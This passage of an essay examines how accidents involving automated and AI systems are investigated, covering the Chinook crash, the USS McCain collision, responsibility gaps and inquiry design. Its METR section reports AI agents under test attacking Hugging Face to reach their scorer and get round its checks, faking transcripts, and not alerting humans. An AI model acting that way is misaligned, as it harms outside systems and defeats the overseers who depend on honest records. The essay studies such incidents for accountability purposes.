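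Investigators had little evidence because the Chinook had no voice or data recorder and fire had damaged most of the wreckage. The navigation computer showed that the crew had selected the next point on their route when they were less than a nautical mile from a point near the lighthouse. The computer should then have indicated a left turn, but the aircraft kept going towards the high ground. Fog covered the hill. About three seconds before impact, the Chinook was climbing at 1,000 feet a minute at a ground speed of 174 knots. It was rising roughly one foot for every 18 forward, while the hill rises about one foot for every six between the lighthouse and the summit.

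A three-officer RAF Board of Inquiry thought the most probable explanation was that the crew had chosen too slow a climb, but it did not find either pilot negligent. Two senior officers then reviewed its report. Air Vice Marshal John Day concluded that both pilots had been "negligent to a gross degree", and Air Chief Marshal William Wratten agreed.

RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The rule existed because the procedure was so unfair to the dead, who had no representative and no appeal. A living airman could see the evidence, question witnesses and have the whole case heard again before any punishment.

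There were good reasons to doubt the aircraft. In 1993 the Ministry of Defence's own testers had declined to support the Mark 2's release, partly because they could not verify the FADEC software. The ministry released it anyway, with restrictions. Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* describes a separate review by the contractor EDS-Scicon, which examined less than 20 percent of the code, found 485 anomalies and abandoned the review. At that rate, the whole program would have contained more than 2,400 anomalies.

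The ministry had answers to this. Its top civil servant, Kevin Tebbit, told a parliamentary committee that EDS-Scicon's method was "inappropriate" for FADEC, according to Computer Weekly's *MoD did not tell the whole truth on Chinook software*. FADEC had also let an engine run too fast in an earlier ground test, but a minister told Parliament that the software had since been redesigned (Hansard, 1999). An anomaly in code also does not necessarily cause trouble in flight. The best evidence against a FADEC failure came from A. N. Cable, the civilian inspector who examined the wreckage and found signs that both engines had been working normally. But Cable could not rule out a jam in the flight controls, and reported that nobody could verify that the aircraft had been fit to fly.

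Later inquiries did not support the two senior officers' finding of gross negligence. In 1996 a Scottish sheriff said that the evidence did not establish a cause. Committees of the House of Commons and the House of Lords rejected the finding in 2000 and 2002 respectively. The ministry kept defending it and asked for new evidence, although the main objection was that the old evidence had never been enough.

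In *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011) recommended setting the finding aside. They concluded that Day had disregarded Cable's statement about the aircraft's condition. Neither senior officer had considered why two experienced pilots would act against their training; both had dismissed the question as speculation and filled the gap in the evidence by presuming negligence. Officials had also failed to tell the defence secretary of the day that the Board and its reviewers disagreed. The government accepted the recommendation, and the defence secretary, Liam Fox, apologized in the Commons to the pilots' families (Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011).

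The result is weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem. Under the RAF's rule, as Philip and colleagues read it, even a speculative doubt was enough to clear the pilots, so somebody who thought it 95 percent likely that they had been careless would still have had to clear them. The sheriff's conclusion is more informative, because the sheriff needed only to find the Board's explanation more likely than not and was unable to.

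The Chinook case is therefore good evidence that an authority can blame operators without proof. Nobody has established what caused the crash, so the case isn't good evidence that the system was at fault. The people who put the Mark 2 into service avoided comparable blame. The Commons committee pointed out that the reviewing officers were also responsible for keeping the Mark 2 operational, and it questioned how objective they could appear to be, though not their integrity.

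Thirty-two years later the families are still trying to find out what happened. The families' lawyers say papers released in 2026 show that officials wanted to close down discussion of the aircraft's safety; the ministry would not comment during legal proceedings (BFBS Forces News' *Chinook crash families see newly released documents*). In July the High Court blocked the families' claim for a new investigation because they had brought it too late (BFBS Forces News' *'Absolutely heartbroken': Chinook crash victim's daughter responds after legal claim thrown out*). The Chinook Justice Campaign has since asked to meet the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

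### The USS McCain collision

The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain on 21 August 2017 is a better test of Elish's idea, because the ship's systems kept logs and the sailors on the bridge survived. McCain was approaching Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes when it turned into the path of the oil tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with a touch-screen system built by Northrop Grumman. The Navy wanted it partly because the bridge would then need fewer sailors. Miller, Rose and colleagues, investigative reporters at the news outlet ProPublica, found that the system had issued alerts 63 times that August, mostly about steering and mostly resolved quickly. The ship had no technician with specialized training to maintain it, because senior officers had waived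 that requirement. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, did not trust the automated functions in crowded waters and preferred a backup mode.

| Time | What the crew did | How the controls contributed |
|---|---|---|
| About 4:36 a.m. | Sanchez ordered backup mode after another false alarm | In this mode, one station could take the steering without the other station's agreement |
| About 5:20 | Sanchez split the job between two sailors, one steering and one controlling speed, and the steering went to the wrong one | Only a small box of green text showed which station had control |
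| 5:20:39 | The helmsman reported a loss of steering | The steering still worked, but from the next station |
| Next two minutes | A sailor slowed the ship, but only the left propeller responded | The two propeller controls had separated while the crew transferred them |
| 5:23:01 to 5:23:27 | Steering passed to the stern, back to the bridge and to the stern again | Many sailors misunderstood what the red override button did |
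| 5:23:58 | The ships collided | |

In its public summary that November, the Navy blamed the crew, saying the collision "resulted primarily from complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", as quoted in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The Navy also acknowledged in the summary that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to work the console in a steering failure. So the Navy had noticed the problem with the console but described it as a gap in the sailors' knowledge.

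The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. It listed the crew's mistakes and the backup mode as contributing factors. The touch-screen design is not in the statement of probable cause, but number 23 of the board's 27 findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that the design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

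The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge just before trial. Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand and forfeited $6,000. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training sailors on the system, had received at most an hour of instruction on it. He also pleaded guilty to dereliction, and the judge refused a request to let him keep his rank, which was worth about $200,000 in retirement pay. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, had joined the Navy that February and had steered the ship alone only six times before that night. Bordeaux lost pay and rank.

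Butler's case best fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The charge included failing to gain a proper understanding of the system, yet the Navy's own review found that its training schools did not teach the skills needed to maintain the system, and the system's manual did not fully explain how to use it.

Sanchez's case is more mixed. Three officers had recommended putting extra sailors on watch earlier, but Sanchez declined so that the crew could get another hour of sleep. The decision carried a known risk, but the reason for it was not a bad one, since the NTSB later found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued. The NTSB also thought that pressing the override button on the bridge when steering first seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision. Sanchez had also split steering and speed control between two sailors. The NTSB criticized doing this so close to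 other ships, but the Navy later ordered every captain of a destroyer with this system to split the controls the same way.

Blame went beyond the nearest operator and up the chain of command, but it missed the people who had bought and built the controls. The Navy fired or forced out five commanders above Sanchez, including four admirals. But according to Miller and colleagues, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system faced any known consequences. *Machine Failing* adds that the Navy modernized the system without consulting its own experts on how people use controls. Northrop Grumman kept the work and will install the improved version.

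A collision two months earlier suggests that automation may not have been why the Navy blamed McCain's officers. USS Fitzgerald, which did not have the new navigation system, hit a cargo ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The Navy prosecuted the ship's captain and a junior officer too. It later dismissed those cases for legal reasons and planned letters of censure instead, ProPublica reported. The Navy has a strong tradition of holding captains responsible for their ships, and it would probably have blamed McCain's officers whatever controls they had, although the touch screens changed how much of that blame they deserved.

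### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry about the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the *responsibility gap*. Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can change the rules it acts on, so its makers can no longer predict what it will do and its operators cannot control it closely. If it then harms someone, neither group meets the conditions for responsibility.

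Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers did not choose the target, and they may have warned the army that the weapon could do this. The commander ordered the weapon into action but did not choose the target either. The weapon chose it, but punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

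One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without choosing each result. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon mistakes 2 percent of lorries for rocket launchers, and sends it along a road used by 200 civilian lorries. The commander has accepted about four wrongful attacks, even though nobody could predict which drivers would be hit. If the army never measured the error rate, responsibility moves to whoever approved the weapon without testing it. This reply seems right for most realistic cases, since armies can usually test a system before they use it.

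Sometimes everyone takes reasonable care and something unforeseeable still happens. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared this in 2016 to the failure of a well-built bridge. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and if engineers meet that standard and people use the bridge properly, a rare collapse may be nobody's fault. On this view, there is no responsibility gap, because nobody deserved blame. The comparison is less reassuring in war, because the people who accept a bridge's risk also get to use it, while civilians under attack have no say in a weapon's error rate.

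In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested a different solution, in which a senior person could volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, so that there would always be someone to punish. But agreeing to take punishment does not make a person deserve it, and the volunteer could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

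Matthias's argument also applies more to some systems than to others. It was about machines that keep learning in use, whereas many trained models stay fixed between updates. Investigators can rerun a fixed model, and its owners can measure how often it errs in given conditions, though neither can predict every individual mistake. The doctrine of command responsibility leaves a narrower gap in the law, because it holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes and a program cannot commit a crime. These arguments show that AI could leave nobody to blame for a death, but not that this happens often.

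### Whether people blame a person less when a machine was involved

When Lufthansa's fares jumped, the airline was quick to blame its automated booking system. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) opens with this example and describes an experiment on whether the excuse works. The experiment compared people who delegated a task to another person with people who delegated it to a machine. When the outcome was bad, those who had delegated fared better if a machine had caused the failure. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it may have been small.

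Edmond Awad and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result in 2020. They asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When both a human and a machine made errors, people blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient toward faulty automated cars.

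The two results may be compatible. In the first experiment a person handed the task over, and in the second the human was still driving and also made a mistake. If that difference explains the results, the same incident could make a crumple zone of an officer who approves each target on a screen, who would attract more blame than the software, while the general who ordered the system's adoption would attract less than if people had done the work. This is a guess from two different experiments, and nobody seems to have tested both positions in one study.

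In a 2023 study by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy, people gave some of the responsibility for what happened to a car warning system that used AI, but not to a purely mechanical one, even though they described both as tools. The label "AI" alone may therefore affect how people assign responsibility. This matters for inquiries because a contractor can choose whether to call a product AI.

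Experiments with military scenarios only partly support the idea that machines protect commanders from blame. In 2015 James Igoe Walsh asked members of the public about mistakes by autonomous weapons. They held the designers and programmers responsible, but they also continued to hold political and military leaders responsible.

Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019) asked people to judge a dilemma in which a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to attack a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Among those willing to judge the machines, more than 80 percent said the attack should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But people blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they were more likely to see the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision. People may therefore accept a superior's order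 as an excuse more readily than a machine's advice.

The people using these systems may also feel less responsible. In a 2025 study by Aurelia Salatino and colleagues, military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The AI's advice influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI. This could make an operator less careful, but it does not reduce the operator's legal responsibility.

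Participants in all of these studies start out knowing what happened, whereas real investigators have to find out. The participants also have no career, contract or alliance to protect. The studies can show a tendency in human judgement, but they are a poor guide to what an admiral or a defence ministry will do.

### The defence that a system performed as designed

An investigation can properly clear the software. The NTSB had the digital logs from McCain's steering system and found no malfunction. Its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, states that steering control was available at all times. Engineers therefore had no reason to look for a broken part and could focus on how control had moved between stations.

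Three sailors denied touching any control that could have moved the steering. Navy investigators concluded that somebody must have touched one, because the logs showed no fault. That inference is reasonable, but a log records only the kinds of fault that its designers thought to include. The reviewing officers in the Chinook case had also blamed people because they saw no other explanation, though they had far less evidence.

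Blame can miss the right party when people take "no malfunction" to mean "no fault in the design". Kroll and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. As far as anyone could tell, McCain's controls passed verification, but they did badly on validation. Ding points out in *Machine Failing* that claims of flawless software performance usually rely on a narrow definition of failure, which counts only code that misses its requirements.

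The claim that a system performed as designed can mean very little when the system is a trained model. The model's specification seldom lists the right answer for every input, and often sets an average accuracy instead. Suppose a contract requires a classifier to be right 95 percent of the time, and the test set has 9,000 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. The classifier gets 98 percent of the military vehicles right but only 68 percent of the civilian ones. That makes 8,820 plus 680 correct answers, or 95 percent, so the classifier meets the contract even though it mistakes nearly a third of the civilian vehicles for military ones. After a strike on a civilian lorry, the manufacturer could truthfully say that the system had performed as designed.

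Stating accuracy as an average also makes the claim hard to disprove. Any single mistake is consistent with 95 percent accuracy, so one wrongful strike cannot show that the model failed to meet its specification. Omnilert's statement that the process at Kenwood "functioned as intended" is similarly hard to disprove.

An inquiry that wants to use the phrase should therefore quote the relevant requirement alongside the measured behaviour, and say who approved the requirement. It should also say whether the original tests covered conditions like those during the incident, and whether the requirement included the screen and the person reading it. An inquiry that can't provide this information is only repeating the manufacturer's position.

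The manufacturer has a legal reason to take that position. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about a Marine helicopter pilot's death, which his family blamed on an escape hatch that opened outwards and could not be pushed open under water. The court held that military contractors can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. Showing that a system performed as designed can therefore help a manufacturer meet one of these conditions.

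Officials who approved the specification also benefit, because questions about the design lead back to them. Ding argues that boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design process because the officers on them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. An armed force that needs the system may also prefer to keep it in service. After the McCain collision, the Navy still said that the navigation system had not played a major role, but in 2019 it decided to replace the touch-screen throttles with physical ones (Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*). A force can have good reasons to improve equipment that did not cause an accident, but the NTSB had found that these controls made the fatal errors more likely.

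Developers can clear a model of blame too easily even when they are trying to be open, as Anthropic did in its first account of its models' intrusions in 2026. The company had a commercial interest in clearing its models, but it also ran the experiments that disproved its explanation. Few outside investigators could have run them, which is a reason to treat early statements that clear a model as provisional.

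An inquiry is sometimes right to clear the machine. If it wrongly blames a classifier that is more accurate than the analysts who would replace it, the army may withdraw the classifier and kill more civilians as a result. An inquiry should examine more than whether the system met its specification, and clear the system if it passes that fuller examination.

### How often each mistake happens

No one has counted how often blame is misplaced across a representative set of accidents. Writers choose cases such as the Chinook and McCain because the blame looked unfair, so these cases cannot show how common unfair blame is. There are also counterexamples, such as the British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003, which did not hold the Patriot crew solely responsible.

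Even so, the evidence that operators take too much blame is fairly strong. The British government withdrew one finding against operators, and after a collision, an independent investigator found that the controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The experiment on shared control of cars also supports this conclusion. It is reasonable to expect the same mistake in any inquiry where the operator is easy to identify and the designer is not.

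Clearing the system because it met a narrow specification is probably at least as common, since it takes so little effort. A spokesperson can say within hours, before anyone has examined a log, that a product worked as intended. The Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes did something similar, though with much better evidence.

The claim that AI lets people escape blame rests mainly on principle. The laboratory evidence is mixed, and documented cases of a commander avoiding punishment because a machine gave bad advice are hard to find. Armed forces have also excused people without using AI as an excuse, as they did after the Kabul drone strike, and the Navy charged Sanchez with homicide despite the computer on the bridge. Comparing how commanders fared after similar wrongful strikes with and without AI advice would provide better evidence, but armed forces would have to disclose which strikes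 had used it.

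## Who holds the evidence and who should investigate

An outsider who wants to know whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike usually has to ask the armed force that carried it out. That force controls the recordings and the witnesses, and the answer may reflect badly on it. Its own investigators face a different problem, because the people who know most about a failure often fear punishment. Armed forces try to address that fear by running two inquiries into the same event.

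### Safety and legal investigations

A *safety investigation* looks for causes so that the accident does not happen again. A *legal investigation*, often a command investigation, gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public disclosure. The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 6055.07* (2011, revised in 2019) requires the services to keep the two apart. Nobody may work on both for the same accident, and full-time safety staff may not sit on a legal board. The two teams share the site, the physical evidence and factual documents, but not *privileged safety information*, which includes what witnesses said in confidence and the safety investigators' analysis.

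Before an interview, an Air Force safety investigator has to tell witnesses that the service will not use their confidential statements to punish them, as The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) explains. The promise covers only what they tell that investigator, so a witness who repeats the statement to somebody else has no protection for the second statement. According to the Marine Corps' *USMC Ground Mishap Investigation Course*, investigators may offer the promise after aviation accidents, friendly fire and accidents involving complex systems. Complex systems would probably include most weapons that use AI.

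The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) bars commanders from using a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. Service members who misuse privileged information commit an offence under military law. If safety investigators find evidence that a crime caused the accident, they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the authorities.

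The NTSB may investigate accidents that involve civilian aircraft or ships, and it works differently from both kinds of military inquiry. The Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004) describes some of the differences.

| | Military safety investigation | Military legal investigation | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another accident | Gather evidence for claims, discipline and disclosure | Find the probable cause and recommend changes |
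| Witness statements | Sometimes confidential | Not confidential | Relevant parts become public |
| Use against individuals | Not allowed | Allowed | Courts may not admit the board's report as evidence |

After a friendly fire incident, the regional commander must always order a legal investigation, and the service with the greatest losses normally runs the safety investigation. The safety report goes to the regional commander for endorsement before it reaches the service's safety centre, which is awkward if the commander's own staffing or rules of engagement contributed to the incident. For serious accidents involving a weapon or other system, the safety report must also include a hazard analysis from the office that manages the system. This brings procurement officials into the inquiry, but they have to assess their own product.

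The friendly-fire rules apply when a force hits its own side or its allies. The Vincennes shootdown and the Kabul drone strike killed civilians, and the published American inquiries into them were not confidential safety investigations. The US military therefore seems not to use the procedure it designed for learning causes in many of the cases where the public most wants to know the cause.

### What confidentiality protects and what it hides

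Suppose an analyst approved a strike without opening the drone video. Sixty cases were waiting, and a supervisor had praised the staff who cleared them fastest. If admitting this could end the analyst's career, a lawyer would advise saying nothing, and investigators might never learn about the queue or the praise. Keeping testimony confidential can therefore help investigators find organizational causes as well as personal mistakes.

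The US Supreme Court upheld this kind of secrecy in 1984, when it let the Air Force withhold confidential statements from a safety investigation. An Air Force pilot hurt while ejecting was suing the companies that made the equipment, and the companies wanted the statements.

The main objection to secrecy is that it can hide from the public the organizational causes it helps investigators find. The public may see only the legal report, which focuses on who broke a rule, while the analysis of training, workload and design stays in a restricted report. Even if both reports were honest, the public would think the accident was mostly one person's fault.

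The NTSB's record suggests that investigators can learn a lot without promising confidentiality. In its investigation of the McCain collision, it traced the crew's mistakes to poor Navy oversight and published its reasoning. But the NTSB can compel people to hand over evidence, and the McCain's digital logs provided evidence whether or not witnesses were candid. A sensible compromise would keep witnesses' names and statements confidential but publish the facts, the organizational findings and the recommendations. Some witnesses would still be less candid because readers could identify them from their roles, since a missile battery, for example, has only one commander.

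### The barriers that AI adds

A promise of confidentiality may persuade a frightened analyst to talk, but it does nothing to recover a model that a company has replaced.

Secrecy rules are often the first obstacle for investigators. Training images can reveal what a country's satellites are able to see, and a list of a classifier's mistakes would show an enemy how to fool it. These are good reasons to restrict access, but they also let an armed force withhold an embarrassing result, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting secrets or avoiding embarrassment. The United States has still not released its inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

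Even investigators with the right clearance may find that the army does not have the model's weights or training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that there is no standard procedure for getting a provider to disclose evidence, so investigators have to ask the provider for it, even though the provider may soon be a defendant.

The contract may limit what the army can hand over. Under US defence procurement rules, the government normally buys commercial software on the seller's usual licence unless that licence fails to meet its needs. An army could therefore be allowed to run a model but not to inspect its weights or give a copy to an outside laboratory.

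The provider of an online model may send requests to different models without telling the customer, so even a saved version number may not identify the model that produced the output.

Under Mui and colleagues' rule for clinical AI, reviewers record a missing log or an unknown model version as a limitation and, where relevant, as a governance weakness that somebody has to correct. The same rule would be useful for an army because it would stop a force from benefiting from its own poor records. A contract could prevent many of these gaps by requiring the developer to freeze the model within hours of an incident and let investigators run it.

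### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers some of these problems for systems it classifies as high-risk, including several police uses. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies and agencies that hold the logs must keep them for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the inspector general's inquiry at Kenwood, but many lawsuits begin later than that.

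A provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody died. The limit is two days for widespread harm or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule is probably the most valuable to investigators, because it restricts the provider when an update would do the most damage to the evidence.

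These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents since August 2025.

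The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same classifier to a police force and an army, the police version may have to keep logs while the army version does not. The rules may not cover some civilian security systems either, since it is unclear whether a school gun detector like the one at Kenwood would count as high-risk.

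### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting its forces had shot down the airliner. The launcher was a Russian-made Tor, which tracked targets by radar and did not depend on a trained model.

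International aviation rules normally give an investigation to the country where the crash happened, so Iran investigated a shootdown by its own armed forces. Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar, which left the radar's bearings off by 107 degrees. An error that large can make an aircraft to the south-east appear to be in the south-west. The operator mistook the airliner for an incoming threat, could not get a message through to the command centre and fired without permission.

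This explanation could well be true. An outside expert with the launcher's records could quickly test it by comparing the bearing on the operator's screen with the airliner's known position. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, did not get those records or a chance to question the crew. Its Transportation Safety Board complained that Iran had said what happened without properly explaining why. Iran gave little explanation of how a crew could make such a basic mistake unnoticed, or of why it had kept its airspace open while expecting an attack.

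Canada set up its own forensic team, which worked from intelligence, public material and expert advice, without access to the wreckage, the launcher or Iranian witnesses. In June 2021, the team reported finding no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated. It thought the operator had probably acted alone in deciding to fire, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made this possible, especially the open airspace.

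Each inquiry was most specific about what it had evidence for. Iran had access to the crew and the launcher, and gave a detailed account of a misaligned radar and an operator's error. Canada could see from public records that airliners were still taking off, and its firmest findings were about the officials who allowed this. Each government also had an interest in what its inquiry concluded. Better access would have helped Canada test Iran's account of the radar, but even with its access, Iran did not look far up the chain of command.

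Courts in Canada and Iran added two more accounts. In May 2021 an Ontario judge ruled that, on the balance of probabilities, the missile attack had been intentional. Iran had not defended the case, and a month later the Canadian government's own team reached a more cautious conclusion. In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the missile unit to at least ten years in prison and nine other members of the armed forces to shorter terms. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial, saying that it protected senior officials. That July, Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice, arguing among other things that it had failed to investigate and prosecute the case impartially.

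### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, including one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine its records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

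The month before the report came out, METR had described what a full investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The access METR got was good by the standards of the field but well short of what a full investigation would need.

| What a full investigation would need | What OpenAI provided |
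|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that they had exchanged |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since how the behaviour arose was out of scope |
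| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | None |

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the new set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good reason to let investigators return, because they may not know what is missing until they have studied what they were given.

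#### What the records showed about motive

METR found that the agents' aim was somewhat different from the one in early reports, which had suggested that they wanted to steal answers to their test. An AI model labelled the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and each agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer, the software that would grade them, or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent.

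The agents could already produce the right answers. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and were looking for a way around that check, but OpenAI was not running one. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets in the test were also impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents had been given one of these. So the design of the test contributed to the attack, although this does not excuse what the agents did.

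The agents do not seem to have thought that the attack was allowed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, warns against inferring a bad motive from a bad action alone, since researchers who look more closely have often found a harmless explanation. Here the agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task, and in a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers found none that concluded the attack was part of it. A search of the whole set found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

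These findings are reasonably good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but weaker evidence of why, because they rest on written reasoning, which had misled Anthropic that July. METR could not check them by controlled replay, which Anthropic later used on its own model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not say whether training had taught the agents to care so much about their score, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

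The records were also less trustworthy than a ship's data tapes. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained such fakes. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. A successful large fake would be harder to find, so it is only moderately reassuring that they found none.

#### How independent the investigation was

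The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The other 5 percent or so of the agents in the attack had run on this same model. It made mistakes in the analysis, including describing one deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms, and the researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them. Rerunning part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

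OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover its safeguards or planned repairs. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions.

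Commenters on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praised the work but objected to these terms. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted a law forcing companies to submit to investigations after serious incidents. The point about goodwill is fair, but the investigation was still worth having because it corrected the early account of the motive and published facts that embarrassed the company.

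OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company drew partly on the outside researchers' work, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

### Recorders built into the system

Investigators of the Chinook crash had no flight recorder, and they never established the cause. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box" that would continuously save its sensor data and the machine's state. For a targeting system, a recorder would need to save the input, the exact model, its output and score, the operator's screen and what the operator did.

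The recordings would be easy to store. A system that examines 10,000 images a day, at 5 megabytes each, would produce 50 gigabytes a day and about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Soldiers have better reasons to object to recorders. An enemy might capture one, which is a reason to encrypt it, and a recorder on a missile would be destroyed with it. Operators may also resent a device that records every hesitation, and they will try to work around it if commanders use it to discipline them. Recordings would need rules like those for confidential statements.

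AI agents can fake transcripts, as OpenAI's did, so a recorder must also write to storage that the AI cannot reach. Someone other than the force under investigation must be able to read the records. France's air accident bureau read PS752's flight recorders with representatives of several countries present, but those recorders covered only the airliner. The dispute was about the missile launcher, whose records stayed in Iran.

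### Independent boards

In civil aviation, a permanent board independent of the airline and the manufacturer investigates accidents. Such a board can also investigate armed forces. In July 2016 a mortar shell exploded in its tube during a Dutch army exercise in Mali and killed two soldiers. The Dutch Safety Board, a civilian body, traced the accident to the purchase of the shells ten years earlier, when the defence ministry skipped some of its own safety checks and relied on American ones. The defence minister and the head of the armed forces resigned after the board published its report. Officers on a military board might have hesitated to trace the accident to the ministry's own decisions.

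That accident happened in training, where the army could close the site and spare the time. In combat, the site may be in enemy territory. The board's staff would also need security clearance and enough technical knowledge to question a developer. There may be far too many strikes to investigate each one. A board with the power to demand models and logs could choose a few serious cases, investigate them, and publish as much as secrecy rules allow.

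American law already comes close to this in one situation. When an accident involves both civil and military aircraft, the NTSB's investigation takes priority over the military safety investigation, and service members may not take part in deciding the probable cause. No such body investigates when a strike hits a building. Even a strong national board could not make a foreign government cooperate, as Canada found after PS752.

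### Blame-free review

The clinical review that Mui and colleagues propose would suit the much larger number of errors that people catch in time. An analyst who notices that the software has labelled a lorry as a rocket launcher would file a short form recording the image, the wrong and correct labels, and how they noticed the error. A panel would then assign a repair. Armies could do this every week and learn about weaknesses before they killed anyone.

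Mui and colleagues intend their blame-free review to supplement regulation, not replace it, and it would be a poor substitute for an inquiry after a fatal strike. A hospital that reviews a death without blame still faces regulators and malpractice courts, but the relatives of a foreign civilian killed in a strike may have no court to go to. The review also doesn't focus mainly on cyberattacks, so a military version would need people whose job is to look for sabotage.

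### Shared incident reporting

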